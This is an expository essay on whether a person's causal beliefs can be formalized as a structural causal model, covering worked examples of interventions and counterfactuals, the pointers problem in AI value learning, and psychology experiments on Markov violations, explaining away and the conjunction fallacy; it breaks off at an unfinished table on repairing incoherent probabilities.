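# Formalizing a Human's World Model as a Structural Causal Model

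## Structural causal models and the idea that a person's beliefs form one

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how things cause one another. It consists of a fixed set of variables, an equation for each variable that calculates its value from its direct causes and a random noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Judea Pearl developed the theory of such graphs in statistics and computer science in the 1980s. Researchers in medicine, economics and machine learning now use them to work out, for instance, whether smoking causes lung cancer or is merely correlated with it.

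An SCM can also describe a person's beliefs about the world instead of the world itself. Psychologists began using SCMs this way around 2000, and economists from 2016 (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*). The SCM is meant to describe the person's world model, which is whatever in a person or a machine makes it possible to predict, explain and imagine what would happen. Human world models are unwritten, partly perceptual and not fully consistent, whereas an SCM is explicit and consistent. Some proposals for giving an AI human values nevertheless begin by treating a person's beliefs as an SCM, then look for the matching quantities in the AI's own, more detailed model. Whether that first step is legitimate depends on the assumptions that using an SCM requires.

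### Four variables in a patient's file

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, use the example of a doctor thinking about a patient named Hans. The doctor's model has four variables: age, food habits, health and mobility. Age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility. The doctor also believes that older patients eat better but are less healthy, that good food improves health, and that age affects health more than food does. Hans is 93, eats well and moves badly. The doctor can use the model to explain that Hans moves badly because his health is poor, mostly because of his age and in spite of his diet.

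To calculate anything, the doctor needs equations. Let each variable be 0 or 1, so that A = 1 means old and F, H and M = 1 mean good food habits, good health and good mobility. Let each noise term U be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and no noise term dependent on another. Here is a set of equations that respects the doctor's signs and keeps the arithmetic easy:

- A = 1 if U_A < 0.5
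- F = 1 if U_F < 0.2 + 0.6A
- H = 1 if U_H < 0.7 + 0.2F − 0.4A
- M = 1 if U_M < 0.1 + 0.8H

An old patient thus eats well with probability 0.8 and a young one with probability 0.2.

Suppose the doctor only reads files. Of the patients who eat well, 80% are old, so their chance of good health is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, and their chance of good mobility, P(M=1 | F=1), is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.564. Of the patients who eat badly, only 20% are old, and the same calculation gives P(M=1 | F=0) = 0.596, so patients who eat well are slightly less likely to have good mobility.

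Now suppose the doctor puts everybody on a good diet. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes do(F=1). It replaces the equation for food habits with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations alone. Half the patients are still old, so the chance of good health is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and P(M=1 | do(F=1)) = 0.66. Putting everybody on a bad diet gives 0.50. A good diet therefore raises the chance of good mobility by 16 percentage points, although in the files, patients who eat well are 3 points less likely to have good mobility. The results differ because age affects both diet and health, so a patient's diet is evidence of their age unless the doctor chose it.

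When the noise terms are independent and the graph has no loops, the model satisfies the Markov condition, which says that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. For example, once the doctor knows Hans's health, knowing his age does not help further in guessing his mobility. An arbitrary probability distribution over four yes-or-no variables takes 15 numbers to specify, but with these independences the product P(A) P(F | A) P(H | A, F) P(M | H) takes only nine. The smaller model relies on assumptions about which variables are irrelevant to which others, and psychologists have tested whether people's reasoning follows them.

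An SCM also supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, another old patient eats badly, is in poor health and moves badly, and we want to know whether this patient would have moved well on a good diet. The calculation has three steps.

1. Record what happened: A = 1, F = 0, H = 0, M = 0.
2. Infer the noise. Health was poor although any U_H below 0.3 would have made it good, so U_H lies between 0.3 and 1. By the same reasoning U_M lies between 0.1 and 1.
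3. Set F = 1, keep the inferred noise, and solve the equations again. Health is now good if U_H is below 0.5, which has probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If health is good, mobility is good with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If health stays poor, so does mobility.

The answer is about 0.25. For old patients in general, a good diet leads to good mobility with probability 0.5. The probability is lower for this patient because their poor health is evidence that something else is wrong, and that evidence still applies in the imagined case through the noise term.

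Suppose instead that health had two separate noise terms, one for a good diet and one for a bad diet. Every prediction and every effect of an intervention would stay the same, but this patient's counterfactual chance would be 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.44. A doctor's answers about forecasts and treatments therefore can't show which of the two models the doctor holds. Only questions about what would have happened can distinguish them, and the doctor may not have a firm answer to those.

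### Why the variables in someone's head matter

In this example, the doctor observes a gait and a blood test and infers health from them. Health is a latent variable, meaning one that the holder of a model does not observe directly. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the fact that nearly everything people care about is latent. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of others, all of which they infer from light and sound. They also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago can want the friend to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

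An AI might try to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. The person will not rank a world lower because of a massacre that the pictures don't show. If the pictures sometimes include news broadcasts of mass graves, the AI may conclude that the person dislikes seeing massacres in the news, rather than massacres themselves. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions is no better, because nobody can foresee all their effects, and some actions are missing from the person's model of the world, as genetic engineering would have been from a premodern thinker's. Observing the person's choices also fails, because choices depend on the person's estimates and reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of strangers they will never affect.

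Wentworth calls the underlying difficulty the pointers problem. The problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. An AI that reasons with the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about, and in the extreme case the person values something that does not exist.

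Current language models use the word "health" competently, which helps identify a quantity in the AI's model that may match what a person means by the word. Someone still has to check that this quantity behaves like the one in the person's model, including in situations that neither the person nor the AI has encountered.

Wentworth models the human as an expected-utility maximizer whose beliefs form a causal graph. The graph can cover an enormous world because the human evaluates it lazily, storing a rule that generates the details and running it only when they are needed to answer a question. Wentworth uses this model to show the problem in a simple setting and offers no evidence that people work this way. If they don't, the problem would get harder, because there would be no well-defined variables on the human side to find a match for.

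### Matching a coarse model to a fine one

There is a precise account of what a match would be. An abstraction map is a function from the states of a detailed causal model to those of a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, express this as a single equation. Let τ translate detailed states into coarse states, and let ω translate interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarse one. Then for every intervention i under consideration,

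τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result into the coarse model must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the coarse model. Geiger and colleagues use this condition to judge whether a simple algorithm faithfully describes what happens inside a neural network. The condition isn't specific to neural networks, so the coarse model could also be a person's.

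Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the condition with an election. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements alike. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the three group totals and the winner. It is a sound summary if, for every choice of advertisements, it gives the same probabilities as running the detailed model and adding up the votes. The example works only because nobody intervenes on a single voter, since forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious translation into group totals. Grouping variables also fails when it hides a difference that matters, such as when two detailed states have the same total but lead to different outcomes.

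The condition requires the person's side of the match to include answers to questions of the form "what if someone set this to that?" A list of correlations would not be enough, which is why the proposals use an SCM and why it matters whether people have anything like one.

### The hypothesis that causal beliefs are an SCM

Zečević and colleagues hypothesize that an SCM can formally capture the parts of a person's mental model that encode causal relations among the variables of interest. They concede that the mental model as a whole is not in general an SCM. They argue that people judge both whether one thing causes another and how strongly, and that SCMs represent both kinds of judgment. For example, people suppose that an average car accident harms mobility more than an average workout improves it.

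A diagram with plus and minus signs and a few weights can record that accidents matter more than workouts, just as a structural causal model can. The explanation of Hans's mobility needs nothing more. Zečević and colleagues prove that their method for generating such explanations works with any table of numbers that assigns an effect to each pair of variables. The method doesn't use the noise distribution, which counterfactuals depend on. Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than their hypothesis, namely that people have causal graphs with rough strengths attached. Their questionnaire about causes and effects, given to 22 people, also produced graphs of this kind.

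If the full hypothesis held, one could measure how far two people disagree by summing the differences between their causal strengths and adding a term for the difference between their noise distributions. Zečević and colleagues show that this measure is a proper distance for linear models. But it applies only when both people's models have the same variables, and a doctor and a patient may use different variables to describe the body.

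*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how behavior could refute the hypothesis. A person ranks actions that set some variables to chosen values, possibly on a condition, such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars." If the rankings satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if they had a causal model, a probability distribution over its noise variables, and a utility function over outcomes. The person's indifference between actions reveals the model's equations. Suppose every detail of a patient's situation is fixed, and a doctor compares improving the patient's diet with improving the diet while also making the patient's health good by some separate means. If the doctor cares about the patient's health but is indifferent between the two actions, the doctor must believe that improving the diet alone would make the patient's health good.

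This method has an advantage over asking people to draw arrows, because it recovers equations as well as a graph. But it is very demanding, since the person has to rank every conditional action that can be built from variables the investigator chose beforehand, including many actions that nobody has ever thought about. The resulting model fits the person's choices, but it may or may not resemble how the person thinks.

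### What good performance requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what any agent, not just a human, must know to keep doing well when conditions change. Their agent observes some features of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the expected utility it gives up compared with the best available policy. Someone then shifts the environment by intervening on its variables, or by picking at random among several interventions, and tells the agent about the shift. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's regret stays below some bound δ under all such shifts, to every variable, including hidden ones.

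The decisions of such an agent are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0. For small δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may omit weak causal links. The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a variable never affects expected utility. The proof covers only decisions, such as diagnosis or prediction, that do not alter the environment on which the utility depends, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend further.

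A simple example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A doctor prescribes either exercise, worth +1 if the patient is in good health and −1 if not, or rest, worth 0. Patients on the ward have had a new treatment, and q is the chance that a treated patient is in good health. The doctor then faces a lottery in which the next patient is someone in good health with probability p and one of the treated patients otherwise. The expected value of exercise is now p + (1 − p)(2q − 1), and a doctor with zero regret switches from rest to exercise when this value crosses zero. If the switch comes at p = 1/4, then q must be 1/3. If we allow a regret of up to 0.1, the same switch is compatible with any q from about 0.27 to 0.40. Richens and Everitt prove that decisions in enough lotteries of this kind determine the whole model, including relations among variables that the agent never observes.

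The evidence on whether people meet the assumption is mixed. Ambuehl and colleagues apply the theorem to humans as well as machines, and they present evidence that people can reason well about causes. People distinguish what they observe from what they bring about, and even young children show the main signs of causal thinking. In a standard puzzle about interpreting a positive mammogram, people are less likely to ignore how rare cancer is when they are told that benign cysts can cause false positives. But the same survey is largely about people whose causal beliefs are mistaken. For example, a voter sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to reduce. A firm advertises every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. If the advertising budget changed, the firm's regret could be large.

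People therefore come close to low regret under every possible shift at best in a few areas they know well, as an experienced doctor might on a ward or a mechanic with a familiar engine. Elsewhere the theorem does not apply, because its premise fails. The voter may well hold a causal model, but a false one. This limits the theorem's use for the pointers problem. The theorem guarantees that a competent agent has learned the true model, but there is little difficulty in matching a true model to an accurate AI's, and the hard cases are those where the person is wrong.

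One can adapt the approach to beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a similar result for agents that pursue many goals, notes that one can recover something like an agent's subjective world model by assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that, like humans, have an incomplete view of a partly random environment. The adaptation has two limitations. It assumes that people act well on their beliefs, but people with bad habits or weak wills do not. It also recovers only the probability of each next state after each action, which is a world model but not yet an SCM, because these probabilities do not in general determine whether one variable causes another.

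"Learned" also has a weak sense in these theorems. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, so an outsider could reconstruct the model with enough queries. The agent need not store a graph or be able to report one.

### The case that SCMs fit everyday thinking badly

In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) accept that people think causally but deny that SCMs are a good description of how they do it. The human niche is their term for the environment, limits and goals that human thinking has to deal with. They list eight assumptions or practices that usually come with SCMs, and explain what each makes possible and where it goes wrong.

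| Assumption or practice | What it makes possible | Trouble in everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already chosen and measured the variables | Learning reduces to finding arrows and equations | People start from raw sights and sounds |
| If two things are correlated, one causes the other or they share a cause | Proposing causes from correlations | Some relations are not usefully causal, such as that between being a bicycle and having wheels |
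| Arrows point one way and never form a loop | Efficient calculation | Mutual influence is awkward to express |
| The aim of learning is the true model | Mathematical guarantees | The best model depends on one's goals and limits |
| Noise terms are independent | No hidden common causes to worry about | Hidden common causes are nearly everywhere |
| Equations are deterministic, with all uncertainty in the noise | Precise identification, easy counterfactuals | Simulations have to be very accurate |
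| Intervening on one mechanism leaves the others alone | The do-operator and its rules | Often nobody can change one mechanism by itself |
| Knowing one mechanism is no help in guessing another | Learning structure from data | Similar things work in similar ways |

Lange and Kording write for people who build machine learning systems, and some of these complaints are weaker when the aim is to describe beliefs, because an SCM can represent a person's model even if that model is false or cannot be recovered from data. Other complaints can be answered within the theory. Some versions of SCMs allow loops, and Lange and Kording themselves point out that counterfactuals need only some unobserved quantity that carries over into the imagined case, not deterministic equations or independent noise.

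The complaint about similar mechanisms is harder to answer. Someone who walks into a dark room and finds an unfamiliar push button on the wall will guess that it works the lights, because toggle switches do. An SCM of the room could include an arrow from button to lamp, but the reason for drawing it comes from knowledge about kinds of objects, which a fixed list of variables and equations can't represent. Lange and Kording make the related claim that people have many internal models, not just one, and build new ones as the situation demands. A cyclist planning a route thinks of the bicycle as one thing with a speed, but thinks about sprockets and links when the chain breaks.

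Wentworth's lazily evaluated graph also yields different pieces for different questions, so the cyclist's change of view is not in itself an objection to it. The disagreement is over whether the pieces fit together, that is, whether one underlying model could have generated all of them. If they do, it makes sense to speak of the person's latent variables. If they contradict each other, there are several candidates for what the person means by "health" or "bicycle", and someone has to choose. The hypothesis of Zečević and colleagues could be right about any one piece and still not settle this, because it covers only the variables of interest at the time. Lange and Kording grant that SCMs are very useful in medicine and economics, where experts have fixed the variables in advance and the assumptions roughly hold.

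How well an SCM describes a person's beliefs differs from one stretch of thinking to another. For any particular case, one can ask what an SCM captures, where it fails, what repair has been proposed, and what drawbacks the repair has. One such case is a ring of dominoes, an example that Lange and Kording take from the machine learning researcher Taco Cohen. Each domino can knock over either neighbor. Once somebody pushes one in a given direction, the rest fall in order, and an SCM describes that sequence well. It fails to describe the ring before the push, because the arrows run clockwise or counterclockwise depending on the direction of the push, and no single loop-free graph over the dominoes contains both. The repair is to give every domino a separate variable for each moment in time, which removes the loops because arrows only run from earlier to later. But the model then needs hundreds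 of variables to represent a person's single thought that if any domino falls, they all fall.

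## Predictions about a small economy that break the model's independence rules

Psychologists test whether people respect the Markov condition by teaching them a small causal system and then asking for probabilities. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a typical task. University students learn about an economy with three variables, which are interest rates, the trade deficit and retirement savings. Each has a normal value and an unusual one. The students read that low interest rates cause small trade deficits, because cheap loans let businesses buy modern equipment and export inexpensive products. They also read that low interest rates cause high retirement savings. They then answer questions on a scale from 0 to 100%, such as how likely a small trade deficit is in an economy with low interest rates and normal retirement savings.

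The task gives the students the variables and the arrows, so it avoids the problem of where people's variables come from. It doesn't give them any probabilities, so no single answer is correct, but the Markov condition still restricts the answers. Once the students know the interest rate, the level of savings should not change their estimate of the trade deficit, however strong they think the two links are.

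Some versions of the task do give people numbers. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) showed people 32 example cases of a system with this structure. Their cases, applied to the economy, are as follows.

| Interest rates | Trade deficit | Retirement savings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | small | high | 9 |
| low | small | normal | 3 |
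| low | normal | high | 3 |
| low | normal | normal | 1 |
| normal | small | high | 1 |
| normal | small | normal | 3 |
| normal | normal | high | 3 |
| normal | normal | normal | 9 |

Of the twelve economies with low interest rates and high savings, nine (75%) have a small deficit. Of the four with low interest rates and normal savings, three (also 75%) have a small deficit. Savings help predict the deficit only when the interest rate is unknown. The chance of a small deficit is then 10 in 16 if savings are high and 6 in 16 if they are normal, because economies with high savings are more likely to have low interest rates.

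### Observing and intervening

People are fairly good at distinguishing a variable they observe from one that somebody sets. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told 78 students that every rocketship has two components and that component A causes component B to operate. About half had to suppose that B was not operating, and 68% of them said A would still operate. The others had to suppose that B was "prevented from operating", and 89% of them said the same. Preventing B is an intervention, so B's failure is no evidence about A. The vaguer wording left open the possibility that B was not operating because A had failed.

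In a larger experiment by Sloman and Lagnado, some of the 238 students read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. Of these, 79% said that A would still have occurred if B had not. Other students read the same statements in the form "if A then B", and only 36% of them gave the corresponding answer. The students therefore applied something like the do-operator when they reasoned about causes, but not whenever they reasoned about conditions.

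In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) set a harder test, because participants had to predict the results of interventions after learning from observations alone. In one system of substances in animals' blood, P raises both H and X, and X raises S. These links never fail, and P is high in half of the animals. An observer who finds that H is high can conclude that P is high, and therefore X and S are too. But if someone raises H with an injection, H is no longer a sign of P, and S is high with probability 0.5. Over four experiments, people made different predictions for observations and interventions, and their predictions reflected both the arrows and the strengths of the links.

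These results favor treating people's beliefs as an SCM rather than as a list of correlations. But when people use some observed facts to predict others, their predictions can break the model's independence rules.

### Two persistent errors

Students treat one effect as evidence for the other even when they already know the interest rate. They rate a small trade deficit as more likely if savings are high than if savings are normal. Psychologists call this a Markov violation. More than a dozen studies have found it, and the difference is often around 10 points on the 100-point scale. It also occurs in chains, where people still use the first variable to predict the third after they have learned the second, and in systems with two independent causes, which people treat as correlated.

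People don't always make this mistake. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which causes always produced their effects, and participants almost entirely ignored the irrelevant variable. In another, about two thirds of participants consistently recognized that fixing the middle variable in a chain blocks the influence of the first. Violations are common when the links are uncertain and people have to reason from a verbal description of real-world variables.

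The other error concerns explaining away, which means that once an effect is known, learning that one cause was present lowers the probability of the other causes. Suppose a friend has a headache, and the only possible causes are flu and alcohol. Each is present half the time, independently of the other, and each produces a headache half the time when present. Given the headache, the chance of flu is 71%. It falls to 60% if the friend drank last night and rises to 100% if the friend did not.

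People usually adjust in the right direction, but too little. Rehder and Michael Waldmann asked 48 students about systems with two causes and one effect. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports that when the effect was present, the students' estimate of how likely one cause was averaged only 9 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) fitted a causal network to the same students' answers. A network with the average fitted values would give a difference of about 18 points.

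In 2025, Dettki gave these tasks to more than 20 language models. Of the 30 models and settings tested, 27 explained away, most of them more strongly than the students. OpenAI's o3 showed no Markov violations. Dettki, Lake and colleagues also tested four older models that year, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not explain away.

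### How a correct network could give wrong answers

One possibility is that people hold the network they learned and calculate with it badly. Zachary Davis and Rehder proposed a specific version of this idea in 2020, the mutation sampler. It assumes that people imagine concrete cases one after another and count them. The economy has only eight possible states, the rows of the table above, and the procedure works like this:

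1. Start at a prototype, meaning a state that fits all the causal links at a glance. Here the prototypes are the first row, where all three unusual values are present, and the last row, where all are absent.
2. Pick one variable and change it, which gives a neighboring state.
3. Decide whether to move there by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. If the new state is at least as probable as the current one, move. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. For example, the second row is a third as probable as the first, so a proposed move from the first to the second succeeds one time in three. After a failed move, count the current state again.
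4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop after a small number of samples, perhaps a dozen.
5. To estimate the chance of a small deficit given low interest rates and high savings, take the sampled states that have low interest rates and high savings, and work out what fraction of them have a small deficit. If there are none, answer 50%.

With enough samples, this procedure reproduces the probabilities in the table, but a short run contains too many states like the one it started from. In runs of 12 samples, including the first, with half the runs starting at each prototype, the two prototypes make up 62% of the sample on average instead of 56%. When interest rates are low, the average counts then imply a 79% chance of a small deficit if savings are high and a 75% chance if savings are normal, so savings seem to matter when they don't. Only one economy in eight has low interest rates and normal savings,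 so many short runs contain no such economy and give the default answer of 50%, which widens the gap.

The same bias weakens explaining away. A run that starts with everything present contains too many cases where both causes occur, so each cause looks like evidence for the other. Starting at a prototype is still a sensible shortcut, because Davis and Rehder showed that, for a fixed number of samples, it usually makes answers more accurate overall than starting elsewhere.

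The sampler also predicts that the error should reverse when a cause produces one effect and prevents the other. Suppose that low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high savings. In the prototypes, a small deficit goes with normal savings, so people should treat high savings as evidence against a small deficit. Rehder found this reversal in 2024. When low interest rates prevented both effects, the error returned to its usual direction. The sampler predicts this too, because the prototypes then contain both effects or neither.

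### An experiment in which the violations disappeared

For the 2025 experiment, Rehder added a fourth variable, job mobility. Interest rates affect the trade deficit and savings, and both affect job mobility. Someone who knows the interest rate but nothing about job mobility should not treat savings as evidence about the deficit. For half of the 112 students, every cause made its effect more likely, while for the others, one of the two links into job mobility was inhibitory. Some of them read that high retirement savings prevent high job mobility because workers with secure finances have less reason to look for better-paid jobs.

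With this change, low interest rates make high job mobility more likely by one route and less likely by the other, so no combination of the four values fits all four links. According to the mutation sampler, there is no prototype in this case, and people start from an arbitrary state. Short runs are still inaccurate, but they no longer favor states in which all four values go together.

The average violation was 9.6 points when all the links were positive and 2.5 points in each of the two groups with an inhibitory link. The three groups differed significantly (F(2,109) = 5.77, p = 0.004). The violation was clearly greater than zero in the all-positive group but not significantly different from zero in the other two.

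Rehder used the sampler to predict correctly where the errors would vanish, but the sampler's exact mechanism has weaker support. In the groups with an inhibitory link, a sampler without prototypes fitted the answers only slightly better than one with prototypes. A network that calculates without error fitted better than both, once Rehder allowed for the sampler's extra parameter. This is expected if the bias had gone, but it means that these groups provide no evidence of sampling itself.

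### How the wrong answers could be right

The students may instead calculate well enough but use a different network from the one in the instructions. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and causes weight loss. If jogging is the only thing that connects the two, then for someone who already knows whether a person jogs, that person's fitness should be no help in predicting their weight loss. But cycling also affects both. A fit person who doesn't jog may well cycle, and so is more likely to have lost weight. Anyone who takes cycling into account will seem to violate the Markov condition even though their reasoning is correct.

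An unstated cause can easily be strong enough to produce the violations of independence that psychologists observe. Suppose a student believes that half of economies have a competent government, regardless of interest rates. When interest rates are low, a competent government makes a small deficit and high savings each 90% likely, and an incompetent one makes each 60% likely. The chance of a small deficit is then 75% on average, but it is 78% if savings are high and 66% if they are normal, because normal savings suggest an incompetent government. This 12-point difference is about as large as the observed violations, even though the student has made no mistake.

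The best evidence for hidden causes comes from a 2013 experiment by Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe. Some participants read, for example, that the intense sunlight in Africa leads people there to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. Others read that people there wear sunglasses because of the sunlight and long sleeves to protect against malaria. When both effects had the same explanation, learning that one was absent reduced the average estimate for the other from 75.8 to 66.5. With different explanations, it fell only from 75.1 to 72.0. The larger drop is reasonable, since someone in Africa who doesn't wear sunglasses may live in a less sunny part of it. The mutation sampler can't explain the difference, because both stories have the same arrows, with the same signs, and the same prototypes.

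Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, also find that people allow for causes that the instructions don't mention. In the networks that best fit people's answers, the stated causes sometimes fail to produce the effect, and the effect sometimes occurs without them. The Markov condition still holds if each effect has its own unmentioned causes, independent of one another, so a violation is correct only if there is a shared unmentioned cause, such as cycling. Separate background causes justify weaker explaining away, since the headache might be due to something other than flu or alcohol, but the network that gives a difference of 18 points already includes them.

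Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, looked for signs that people assume a connection between the causes. Their 37 participants read about three kinds of mosquito that transmit an invented disease, Ling fever. If the mosquitoes transmit it independently, learning that one kind bit someone who definitely doesn't have the fever shouldn't change the chance that another kind also bit them. If two bites together are especially likely to cause the fever, that chance should fall. "The same" was the most common answer and more common than expected from guessing, but "lower" was almost as common.

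The mosquito experiment also suggests a simpler reason for weak explaining away, which is that people may overlook small changes. When the person had the fever and one bite was confirmed, the chance of another bite should have fallen by less than 5 points, and many participants answered that nothing had changed. When one bite was ruled out, the chance of the other should have risen by about 16 points, and most participants correctly answered that it had become more likely.

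Hidden causes do not easily explain the job mobility experiment. If the trade deficit and savings shared a cause, each should be informative about the other whether savings raise or lower job mobility, because job mobility comes later and the students knew nothing about its value. Yet the violations fell by about three quarters when savings lowered job mobility. A defender of hidden causes could reply that four positive links suggest a general notion of a healthy economy, which acts as a hidden common cause, and that a single negative link undermines this impression. This reply is plausible, but it was not a prediction, and it makes the hidden cause depend on the same superficial consistency among the links that determines the sampler's prototypes.

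### Repeated questions and deadlines

Asking the same person the same question many times helps to distinguish the network they assume from how they calculate with it. If people calculated exactly from a fixed network, with or without hidden causes, they would give the same answer each time. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked 29 people six types of question 20 times each, varying the story and wording so that participants would not notice the repetition. Two answers from the same person to the same type of question differed by 11 to 14 points on average, at least as much as a typical Markov violation. Many answers were exactly 50%.

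Kolvoort and colleagues compared five explanations for this variation. A version of the mutation sampler that blends the sample with a mild prior expectation best explained the answers of 59% of the participants. For 28%, the best explanation was correct calculation plus random noise in moving the marker, and for 7% it was correct calculation from link strengths that varied between trials. In most people, at least, the variation fits well with sampling and is hard to reconcile with exact calculation. Because of this variation, a person's answers to separate questions may not fit any single probability distribution.

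But none of the five explanations included an unstated shared cause, so the comparison shows a good deal about how people calculate but little about which network they use. The estimated number of samples per judgment also differs between experiments. It was about 17 in Rehder's experiment and averaged about 70 in this one.

The sampler does not easily explain how deadlines affect people's answers. In the first of two experiments by Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, people had 6, 9 or 20 seconds for each question. If Markov violations come from taking too few samples, less time should make them larger. Tighter deadlines did make people less accurate and moved their answers toward 50%, but Markov violations and weak explaining away stayed about the same. People may stop sampling well before six seconds have passed. In the second experiment, answers too close to 50% were associated with low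 confidence, but Markov violations and weak explaining away were not. We would expect this if people regard the violations as correct.

Each explanation covers only some of the results. Hidden causes explain the effect of a shared mechanism in the sunlight stories, while sampling explains why the violations disappear and why repeated answers vary, though not all of that variation. Most likely, people often add causes to the network they were taught and also calculate with it imprecisely, and how much they do of each varies by person and by story. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account that is widely thought to fit all the results.

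Anyone who wants to recover a person's SCM from their judgments has to separate calculation errors from beliefs about hidden causes. If the 10 points are a calculation error, the modeler should discard them and keep the network, but if they reflect a belief about competent governments, discarding them would remove one of the person's own latent variables. Modeling the calculation requires a set of sampling parameters for each person, and many repeated questions to estimate them. Adding a hidden cause is easier, but some hidden cause will fit almost any pattern of correlated answers, so it needs separate support, such as the person's own account of what else might affect both the deficit and savings. Without that support, the model contains a variable that the person has never named, and nobody can check whether a quantity in an AI's model matches it.

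## The Linda problem and probabilities that do not fit together

Someone whose predictions break the Markov condition may still hold a causal model, one that includes a hidden cause the experimenter did not mention. No hidden cause can explain the usual answers about Linda, a fictional woman. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), describes her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations.

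Participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 88 students with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the second of these as more probable than the first. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and related subjects. Rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone is the conjunction fallacy.

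Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake easier to notice.

| Version of the question | Participants | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 students | 56% |
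| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

People's answers would be reasonable if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but this reading makes little sense when the statement includes "whether or not". A similar experiment with doctors also counts against it. The doctors ranked possible symptoms of patients with, for example, a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who were asked, 60 said they had assumed that a patient with a listed symptom could also have others.

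Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer by judging how closely Linda resembles a typical bank teller or a typical feminist bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by resemblance, the average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the ranks for probability.

### Why no causal model fits

A bank teller is either active in the feminist movement or not, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist).

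The second term can't be negative, so the conjunction can't be more probable than "teller" alone. This holds in every structural causal model, whatever its graph, equations or latent variables, because any values of the noise terms that make Linda a feminist bank teller also make her a bank teller.

A person's credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, are coherent if at least one probability distribution fits them all. Suppose someone gives "Linda is a bank teller" 10% and "Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist" 20%. The smallest change that makes these credences coherent sets both to 15%. But this implies that the person is certain Linda is an active feminist if she is a bank teller, which they never said. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, discarding both answers would be better, because the answers measure resemblance rather than credence.

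### Repairing a contradiction about a cause

Contradictions also occur in ordinary causal beliefs. Suppose a gardener gives four answers about an apple orchard, where C is a late frost and E is a small crop:

- P(C) = 0.3
- P(E | C) = 0.8
- P(E | not C) = 0.2
- P(E) = 0.5

The first three imply that P(E) is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, not 0.5. Adding hidden causes doesn't resolve the mismatch, because this calculation is valid however many other things affect the crop.

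One repair is to discard an answer and calculate it from the other three. Another is to adjust all four answers as little as consistency requires, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared changes. A third is to replace P(C) = 0.3 with the interval from 0.3 to 0.5, since the other three answers imply 0.5.

| Repair | Frost | Small crop if frost | Small crop if no frost | Small crop overall | Frost, given a small crop |
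|---|---|---|---|---|---|
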